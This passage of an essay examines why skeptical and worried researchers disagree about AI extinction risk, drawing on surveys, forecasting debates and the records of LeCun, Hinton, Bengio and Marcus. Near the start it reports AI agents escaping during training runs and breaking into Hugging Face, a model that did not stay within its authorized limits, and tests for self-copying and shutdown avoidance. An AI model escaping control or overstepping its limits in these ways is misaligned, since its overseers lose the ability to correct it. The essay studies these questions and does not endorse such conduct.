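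The September incident was much smaller than the July one, and OpenAI caught it during training, so a skeptic can describe the two as progress. But they also resemble the Comet's first repair, because OpenAI resumed training and an agent found another way out. Two incidents are too few to show which interpretation is right. A falling rate of escapes over many comparable runs would be good evidence for LeCun's view, but the models will also become more capable between runs, whereas the Comet's design stayed the same while investigators tested it.

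Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is the best example so far of the process that LeCun and Ng describe, in which engineers find a fault and hold the product back. OpenAI gave up a launch while competitors continued to sell their models. It made that decision itself, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft even if the manufacturer disagrees.

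## Which reasons separate skeptical researchers from worried ones?

LeCun, Ng and the other well-known skeptics are few, and their reasons may not be typical. Several groups have studied larger numbers of researchers and forecasters, using questionnaires, long structured debates and interview transcripts. Skeptical and worried participants differed most clearly on whether people could still correct a machine that went wrong, and how much time they would have to do it. Beliefs about a machine's drives seem to matter less than LeCun's essays suggest.

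### How many researchers are skeptics?

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals, and about 10 percent replied. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that the mean was 18.3 percent. Because the question also covered loss of power, estimates for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

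Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Estimates close to zero are therefore common among researchers, though still a minority view.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 10 percent from a separate group of 661 researchers, who were asked a narrower question about the chance that people would be unable to control AI and that this would cause such a catastrophe. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower question should have produced a lower median. The change in wording made as much difference to the median as the rise from 2023 to 2024, when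 the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years sooner than in the previous survey. They gave the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right. Many of the researchers probably had no settled view before they read the question.

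The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Across the versions of the catastrophe question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anything from about 5 to 95 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less willing to reply. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

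Hopeful researchers aren't necessarily skeptics. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of those optimists, or about a third of everyone surveyed, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Many experts also see a substantial chance of lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a late-2025 Delphi study, in which people rate something over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the group's. The 272 experts who took part judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and one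 large hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so someone could accept all of these ratings without fearing extinction.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. They might favor this because they worry about extinction, cyberattacks or unemployment, so the figure does not measure how many reject the skeptics' reasons.

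### Nine statements about AI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the reasons behind risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. The invitations also went to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did the study. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

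Field based the statements on interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022 about the standard arguments for extinction risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

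| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
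| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

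Safety researchers and everyone else differ most in how worried they are, so the gaps between their averages roughly show which reasons divide them. Academics and safety researchers are 1.6 points apart on the off switch, 1.3 on whether AGI is too distant, and 1.2 on whether existing methods can produce it. But they are less than 0.4 points apart on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, the subject of LeCun's essay with Zador, and about half of all the experts think it will.

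Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths, rounded to two decimal places (1.86 is 13/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7). If one of them changed a rating by two points, the group's average would move by 0.29, which could erase most of the small difference on drives but not the large one on the off switch. Most of the seven probably came from the same fellowship program, so they may share views that safety researchers elsewhere do not.

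LeCun's doubts about today's technology have more support, since only 27 percent of the experts agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. None of the survey's nine statements covers his claim that general intelligence is a confused idea, so the results can't show whether the experts disagree about it.

The answers also show that calling catastrophic risks "overstated" reveals little about how large a person thinks they are. 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. Those people may think public warnings go too far and still want researchers to work on the problem.

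Field then measured how answers to different statements correlated, and found two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought that AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that anyone could turn them off and that the risks were overstated, and to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected self-preservation drives to emerge also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

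These clusters group statements rather than people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. Suppose half of the experts agree with each of two statements, and the correlation is 0.25. Then 62.5 percent of the experts who agree with the first statement also agree with the second, compared with 37.5 percent of those who disagree with the first. Many experts could hold views from both clusters, and Field's description of two distinct worldviews is stronger than links of that size justify.

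The experts directly contradicted each other about control in their written answers. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another named the belief that people can turn off AIs that misbehave.

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research rather than disagreement with it. As evidence, the paper's abstract states that only 21 percent of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Russell's coffee robot. But in the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept fairly well or better. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. So at least 37 percent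 of the experts had heard of it, and probably many more.

People may also know an idea without knowing its name. Far more of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge than knew the term for the thesis that predicts something similar. The survey also asked about a term from ordinary machine learning, "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. Many people who train models do this every day, yet 43 percent of the experts had at most heard of the term.

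People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared is about 0.05).

The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15 percent of the people who knew this concept well agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about 26 people (23 percent of the sample) knew it well, so the 15 percent is about four people. The 26 probably include the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed, because their average rating of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have given a 4. Without them, the share would rise from 15 to about 21 percent. So part of the effect of familiarity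 may just be the difference between safety researchers and everyone else.

Correlations like these can't show which belief causes which. Reading about the risks may make researchers worry, but researchers who already worry also have more reason to read about them. Someone whose colleagues work on AI safety will probably pick up both the vocabulary and the worry. A survey that questions each person once would find the same correlation in all three cases. The reasons experts give raise the same problem. One expert may think the risks are overstated because people can turn AIs off, while another may find that argument convincing because he already thinks the risks are overstated.

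An experiment can help, because the experimenter decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts, then had them rate the statements again. Three were warnings, one each by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Worry rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and results were similar even for Aschenbrenner's text and the WIRED article, which were very different.

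The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. The result still counts against the idea that most skeptics would change their minds as soon as they saw the argument. Some of the experts had specific objections to what they read, such as that it extrapolated a trend on a graph without considering that progress might level off.

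A longer presentation moved people more, though it had a different audience. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, which lasted about an hour, Nate Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming little outside interference with AI companies, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

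| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if unfamiliarity keeps people from worrying. But before the talk, how much people knew was not significantly related to how worried they were, which does not fit Field's explanation. Only two experts (20 percent) lowered their estimates, too few to support much of a conclusion.

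The event is weak evidence about skeptical researchers. Its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts extinction, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study.

### Eight weeks of argument

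People with settled views may need more than an hour. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran what it calls an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking by video. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

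Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events on many subjects, rather than machine learning researchers. The other two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The study therefore mostly compares generalist forecasters with specialists who were already worried, and it may be a poor guide to the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton, who have the same expertise.

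| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force that shapes the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

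After eight weeks, the worried participants' forecast was still about 170 times the skeptics', down from 250 times. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

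An invented example shows why answering even a good question may narrow the gap between forecasts so little. Suppose a worried participant whose forecast is 20 percent thinks such a finding is 80 percent likely. She would move to 22 percent if the finding came and to 12 percent if it didn't. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.12 percent thinks the finding is only 20 percent likely, and would move to 0.4 percent or 0.05 percent. If the finding comes, the gap grows to 21.6 points, even though the skeptic's forecast more than triples. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gap is 16.8 points, down from 19.9. If both participants had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap would not have changed, because nobody can expect evidence to move her own forecast in a particular direction on average.

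So most of the disagreement was not about anything that people could check by 2030. Nor was it about whether very capable AI will arrive this century, on which the two groups almost agreed. Rosenberg and colleagues trace it to four other questions:

- How long will it take AI to get far beyond humans in every relevant field?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that might lead to human extinction?
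- Will killing every human remain difficult even for an advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the dangers?

The second of these is close to LeCun and Zador's subject, and the last is close to Ng's comparison with aviation. The question about killing everyone is not one of the skeptics' four main reasons, though it directly affects the final factor in the probability of extinction. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined this question.

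Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. The skeptics expected humans to remain the main force in the world for four centuries longer than the worried participants did. Their forecasts of severe harm within a thousand years were close, at 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the worried participants, though severe harm here included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Many of FRI's skeptics therefore doubted that AI would cause severe harm soon, not that it ever could. Many of them also considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

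The groups began from different assumptions about what is normal. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and saw the arrival of a more intelligent species as dangerous in itself. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior in real systems. A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that this difference may come from the subject rather than the people, because anyone who predicts something without precedent has to rely on theory, while a skeptic can point to the historical record.

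The study took place in 2023, when there were few such demonstrations. It came before the shutdown tests and three years before agents broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot show how much those events would have changed its skeptics' views. The peer-reviewed account is Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

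An earlier and larger FRI project had a similar outcome. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed long-term threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views and that the specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI. So far, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Even if one group had done clearly better on those questions, its forecasts for 2100 might not have been more accurate.

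Scientists in other adversarial collaborations also rarely gave up the theory they had started with, so the lack of movement should not be attributed to something peculiar to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that when these scientists described whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent gave an answer too complicated to classify.

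One of FRI's results suggests that arguments only partly explain the disagreement. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers in this way can be sensible, since a well-informed colleague who changes her mind may have learned something. But if each group mostly trusts its own members, the two could keep disagreeing for a long time.

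### Design or emergence?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared the two sides' public arguments in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025. They analyzed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. Finally, they paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for pairs of claims that could not both be true.

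Some disagreements disappear once people settle a different one. Koçak and colleagues called the rest roots. They compared how often each kind of premise was a root with how often it occurred in the arguments. The table's figures for definitions are 100 minus the sum of the other four kinds.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
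| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The two sides mostly disagree about what AI will do and why, and much less about what it does now or what would be good. Differences over definitions contribute very little. If these figures are right, settling LeCun's well-publicized quarrel with Hassabis over the word "general" would resolve almost none of the disagreement about existential risk.

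Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as design versus emergence. In their summary, optimists see AI as a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures its makers cannot fully foresee. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimistic speakers said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it appeared in only six chains of reasoning.

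One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their main disagreement is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four smaller disagreements follow from it. Their other root disagreements are whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether countermeasures that worked against past technologies would work against a danger that allows no second attempt. None of these root disagreements involves the arguments about elephants or a desire for rank.

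The analysis also has weaknesses. Fridman chose the guests, and they are not a sample of machine learning researchers. Across all the AI topics, about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to infer. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. If the models tend to supply a forecast where a speaker had a value in mind, the dispute will look more scientific than it is. But Koçak and colleagues note that the disagreements in FRI's debates, where people had weeks to bring up their values, also seemed to be about forecasts and causes rather than morals.

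Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning that produced their opinion, and they make no claim about why people use the arguments they do. Field's ratings and FRI's discussions have the same problem, because both depend on people to report their own reasons. A skeptic who became confident for some other reason, and later adopted the off switch as his best argument, would give the same answers as a skeptic who was persuaded by the off switch.

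## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Surveys and debates record the reasons people give. They can't show whether LeCun dismisses extinction risk because he trusts engineers, or whether his argument about engineers is a rationalization he found after dismissing the risk on other grounds.

Each side suspects the other of having unstated motives. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and his critics point out that he is building a rival to the language models he criticizes. We can't observe his motives directly, but he has argued about AI takeover in public since at least 2016, so we can compare his statements over time. His trust in engineers seems to be close to the root of his view. His objections to language models probably aren't, because he was just as confident before those models became important and stayed confident after he had to narrow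 some of his claims about them.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on how wishes affect thinking. She argued that people who want to be accurate reason in the way that seems most suitable, while people who want a particular conclusion reason in the way most likely to produce it. In one experiment, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but among men the amount made no difference.

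Kunda also found that people can't believe whatever they like, only what they can justify with arguments that seem reasonable. This constrains them tightly when the evidence is plain, as it is when a bridge has just collapsed, but much less on AI extinction, where nobody can run the experiment and clever people have written good arguments on both sides. An intelligent person with a motive will usually find a good argument, so the quality of an argument is a poor clue to whether a motive led to it.

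Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. In their theory, people readily accept weak reasons for their own side but examine an opponent's reasons carefully. Reasoning should therefore work best when people who disagree argue with each other, but most of the disagreement between skeptical and worried forecasters remained after their eight-week debate.

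Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalization can be useful. People rationalize when they act first and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. Instincts, habits and social norms often guide people well without their knowing why, and rationalizing can turn some of that hidden knowledge into a belief they can use elsewhere. For example, a sailor who turns back out of habit, then decides that the clouds looked wrong, may have learned something true about clouds.

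Other psychologists disagreed with Cushman's account. Altay and Mercier (2020) think that rationalizations protect our reputations, and that they affect our behavior because others hold us to account for them. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that a rationalization sometimes helps people act well by making their beliefs less accurate. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) objects that explaining one's own past actions isn't the typical case of rationalization, and that Cushman's account hides some of the harm.

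That last objection matters here because LeCun is defending an opinion rather than an action. Cushman's idea may still apply to him. LeCun has worked in the field for more than 40 years, and his lack of worry about learning machines may reflect knowledge he can't fully put into words, though he gained it from machines that couldn't resist him.

### What a bad motive can show

When someone has a suspect motive for making a claim, the fact that they make it is weaker evidence that it is true, but the motive does not make their argument false.

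Suppose a buyer thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An impartial expert would call a safe machine safe 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 20 percent of the time. If the expert calls this machine safe, the buyer should be about 82 percent confident that it is. A salesman would call a safe machine safe 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 90 percent of the time, so his word should raise the buyer's confidence only from 50 to about 51 percent. The salesman's assurance is very weak evidence that the machine is safe, but it isn't evidence that the machine is unsafe.

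A person's motives matter much less when others can check his evidence, although he may have left out unfavorable evidence. Readers can check LeCun's argument about elephants for themselves, whatever company he works for. His judgment that engineers will cope is harder to check, and people who accept it are partly relying on his experience, so his motives are more relevant to it.

Critics of the worried researchers sometimes treat an explanation of why people believe in AI extinction risk as a refutation of that belief. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a series of popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization, including nuclear war, overpopulation and now AI. It treats their number as a sign that people want such predictions, whatever the merits of each. But it also says that each has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Past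 false predictions are a reason to doubt a new one, but somebody still has to check the evidence for it.

Shariatmadari (2025) makes a similar point in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, the Guardian's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but Shariatmadari says that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that readers have "every incentive to disbelieve" the book. A reader who feels relieved by LeCun's arguments also has a motive to accept them.

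### Five tests

There are better ways to find out whether a reason drives a view than asking who pays the person's salary. A reason probably drives the view if:

1. It came before the view.
2. The view would change if the reason failed.
3. The person doesn't swap it for another reason when someone refutes it.
4. The person applies it evenly to other questions.
5. People with different interests accept it as well.

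None of this evidence is decisive. A researcher who gives a new reason may be responding honestly to a new technology, and one who has several good reasons needn't change his mind when one of them fails. If people without the suspected motive also accept a reason, then the motive isn't necessary to find it persuasive, but it may still explain why a particular researcher does.

### LeCun from 2016 to 2026

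LeCun already held his present view in February 2016, when he worked at Facebook. In the post that Muehlhauser reproduces, he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and said any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He made the same arguments about stupid mistakes and specialized machines, and claimed that a dangerous AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent".

He wrote that nobody knew how to build an AGI, which suggests he saw it as a hard problem and did not yet reject the idea of general intelligence as confused.

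The following year he put more weight on institutions. In an interview reported in *AI Won't Seek to Dominate Humanity Says Facebook's Head of AI* (AI Business, 2017), he said that society has checks and balances to stop evil from gaining unlimited power. He said that most companies simply maximize profits, and that laws keep the economy from "going haywire". He expected the same of AI, and compared making AI reliable to learning to build airplanes that don't crash.

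| Date | Employer | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Facebook | A takeover would require many stupid mistakes, and any risk is decades away |
| April 2017 | Facebook | Laws and institutions limit power; safety takes time, as it did for airplanes |
| September 2019 | Facebook | Intelligence brings no drive to dominate; nobody would leave out safeguards |
| June 2023 | Meta, Facebook's parent company | Human-level AI does not exist yet, so nobody can know how to make it safe |
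| March 2024 | Meta | Language models cannot plan; engineers will correct guardrails gradually |
| October 2026 | AMI Labs | Current AI is not smart enough; progress is gradual; bad sandboxes caused the incidents |

Trust in engineers appears in some form throughout the record of LeCun's statements. His objection to language models could not have produced his view, because he already held it in 2016, when no one feared language models. The objection could still be sincere, since he had to address language models once people began to worry about them. But the record begins with the view and several reasons already in place, so it can't show which came first.

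LeCun's failed predictions are more revealing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows the object moves with the table, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions.

LeCun later changed or narrowed his claims. He shifted to claims about planning in 2024, later limited his claim about search to "pure" language models, and in Seoul made an exception for mathematics and software, as 박 reported. These were sensible corrections, but his worry about extinction did not increase after any of them.

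Driverless cars are an even better test, because his view of them has changed. He now cites their limits as evidence of what AI lacks, but in the 2016 post he told readers that "your car will soon drive itself better than you can drive it". He wasn't afraid of AI then either, so those limits can't be the source of his confidence, though they may still be good evidence.

His timelines also got shorter without changing his view. The 2016 post put any risk a few decades away, but in the talk that Digital Watch summarizes, he said human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 10 years. If he had been reassured by the distance, the shorter estimate should have made him more concerned. But he expects engineers to design the new machines to be controllable, and if his confidence rests on that, a shorter timeline need not worry him.

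### Is it the engineers, then?

That explanation fits his record best, but his response to the Hugging Face attack is a problem for it too. The attack was evidence against his 2023 confidence in careful testing, but Forlini reports that he blamed the sandboxes and remained unworried. He thought less of OpenAI's engineers afterwards, but was still as confident in engineering in general.

He may be right to separate the two, because bad work by one company doesn't show that good work is impossible. Still, it is hard to say what could change his mind, because he can count any failure that people survive as a lesson. Yudkowsky has the opposite problem, because he can say after any year without a catastrophe that AI was not yet strong enough to cause one. Neither view predicts much that people could observe in time to act on it.

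LeCun's career is a plausible and fairly flattering explanation for his view. For years, much of his field neglected neural networks because they lacked a satisfying theory, even though they worked. When the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in 2017, LeCun replied that the same attitude had led people to abandon neural networks for over a decade. He had seen engineers succeed by trying things first and explaining them later, despite the objections of people who wrongly insisted on having a theory first.

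Russell wants much more theory before anyone builds a very powerful machine, a demand that must have sounded familiar to LeCun. LeCun therefore applies the same rule to safety as to other research, which counts in his favor on the test of evenness. His experience is good evidence about how to make AI work but weaker evidence about how to make it safe, because researchers who choose the wrong method for recognizing handwriting can try again, while those who build an unsafe and very powerful machine may not be able to.

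He is less even-handed about airplanes. In 2017 he pointed to both laws and airplanes to reassure people, but in June 2023 he opposed regulation meant to stall AI development, saying it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key" (Fortune, 2023). He can reconcile these positions by supporting regulation of products but not of research, as governments do with medicines. That distinction is harder to apply when the research itself is dangerous, as with the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

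Marcus uses the same comparison to argue for regulation. He said at a conference that most people would choose not to fly with an airline that asked for deregulation so that it could innovate (Zuckerman, *Govern or Be Governed*, 2025).

LeCun's main reason, his trust in engineers, is also shared by someone whose interests differ from his. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, spent nearly 50 years mechanizing logical reasoning and has no AI start-up to defend. He calls himself "part of the resistance" to AI and has warned for over ten years that it will take people's jobs. He also signed the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yet in an interview with Shapira, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he said that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology run so far out of control that it decided to get rid of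 them. He called that very unlikely, though not impossible.

### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton's record looks quite different. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. He had also become impressed that many copies of one digital model can learn different things and then share everything they have learned, which brains cannot do.

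His earlier calm depended on believing that the danger was far away. His view of the risk changed when he stopped believing this, as we would expect if that reason was driving his view. The timing also fits, since PrivacyTools dates his and Bengio's public warnings to 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

Bengio's views changed less suddenly than people often suggest. He had already warned LeCun about greed and badly chosen objectives in the 2019 Facebook debate, four years before he publicly raised the alarm. AI then progressed faster than he had expected, which made those worries urgent.

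He has also been unusually frank about why he waited. In an essay on his website in August 2023, he discussed how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. He had known about the arguments for years but had treated the danger as remote. His account fits Kunda's description of motivated reasoning almost exactly, because he could always find a respectable justification for his view, which was that there was plenty of time.

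Bengio's account of his views before 2023 does not show that LeCun rejects the risk for the same reasons, even though all three prizewinners had the same reason to want their life's work to be harmless. Bengio also gave that account after changing his mind. People who change their minds have an interest in describing their old view as a psychological lapse, because that makes the new view look like the result of clearer thinking.

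Hinton and Bengio also didn't change their minds independently. They had been colleagues for decades, saw the same new models, and presumably each noticed what the other said. Changing one's mind shows that a view can respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that the new view is correct. They could also have changed their minds because GPT-4 impressed them more than it should have.

### Marcus and the same doubts

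If doubts about language models drove the dismissal of extinction risk, people who share those doubts should hold similar views about the risk. Gary Marcus shares most of them. In the Carnegie Council interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that researchers should stop giving all their attention to models like GPT-3, and that these models would always tend to produce toxic text.

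Marcus has made forecasts that failed and at least one that succeeded. He noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander recalls telling him in 2022 that larger models would get past such failures, and they did. But Marcus would have won the 2024 bet described in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, which he offered against Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025.

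Like LeCun, he explains the successes of recent systems in a way that preserves his older view. He said at the World Science Festival that most progress in the last couple of years came from the "harness", which he considers symbolic AI. He may be right, but whether the progress came from the harness or the model makes little difference to the danger. The same is true of LeCun's distinction between "pure" language models and other systems.

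But Marcus draws very different conclusions about risk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign the extinction statement that followed, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He was more worried that someone would use AI to manipulate markets and make it look like a Russian attack, which might escalate to nuclear war. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reports that he said "I don't know" when asked about extinction.

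In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate of the probability of extinction from "vanishingly unlikely" to about 3 percent, though he was no more impressed by language models than before. He explains the change in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Musk's company, xAI, had just released Grok 4, which produced antisemitic text that the company struggled to stop. Marcus worried about a very powerful and reckless person putting poorly controlled AI into robots and weapons around the world.

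Marcus changed his view when one of his reasons failed. He had assumed that nobody with enough power to cause extinction would be careless enough to do so, and when he lost confidence in that assumption, he raised his estimate of the risk. Doubts about the reliability of AI systems reassure LeCun but worry Marcus, who thinks armies may give unreliable systems jobs they can't do.

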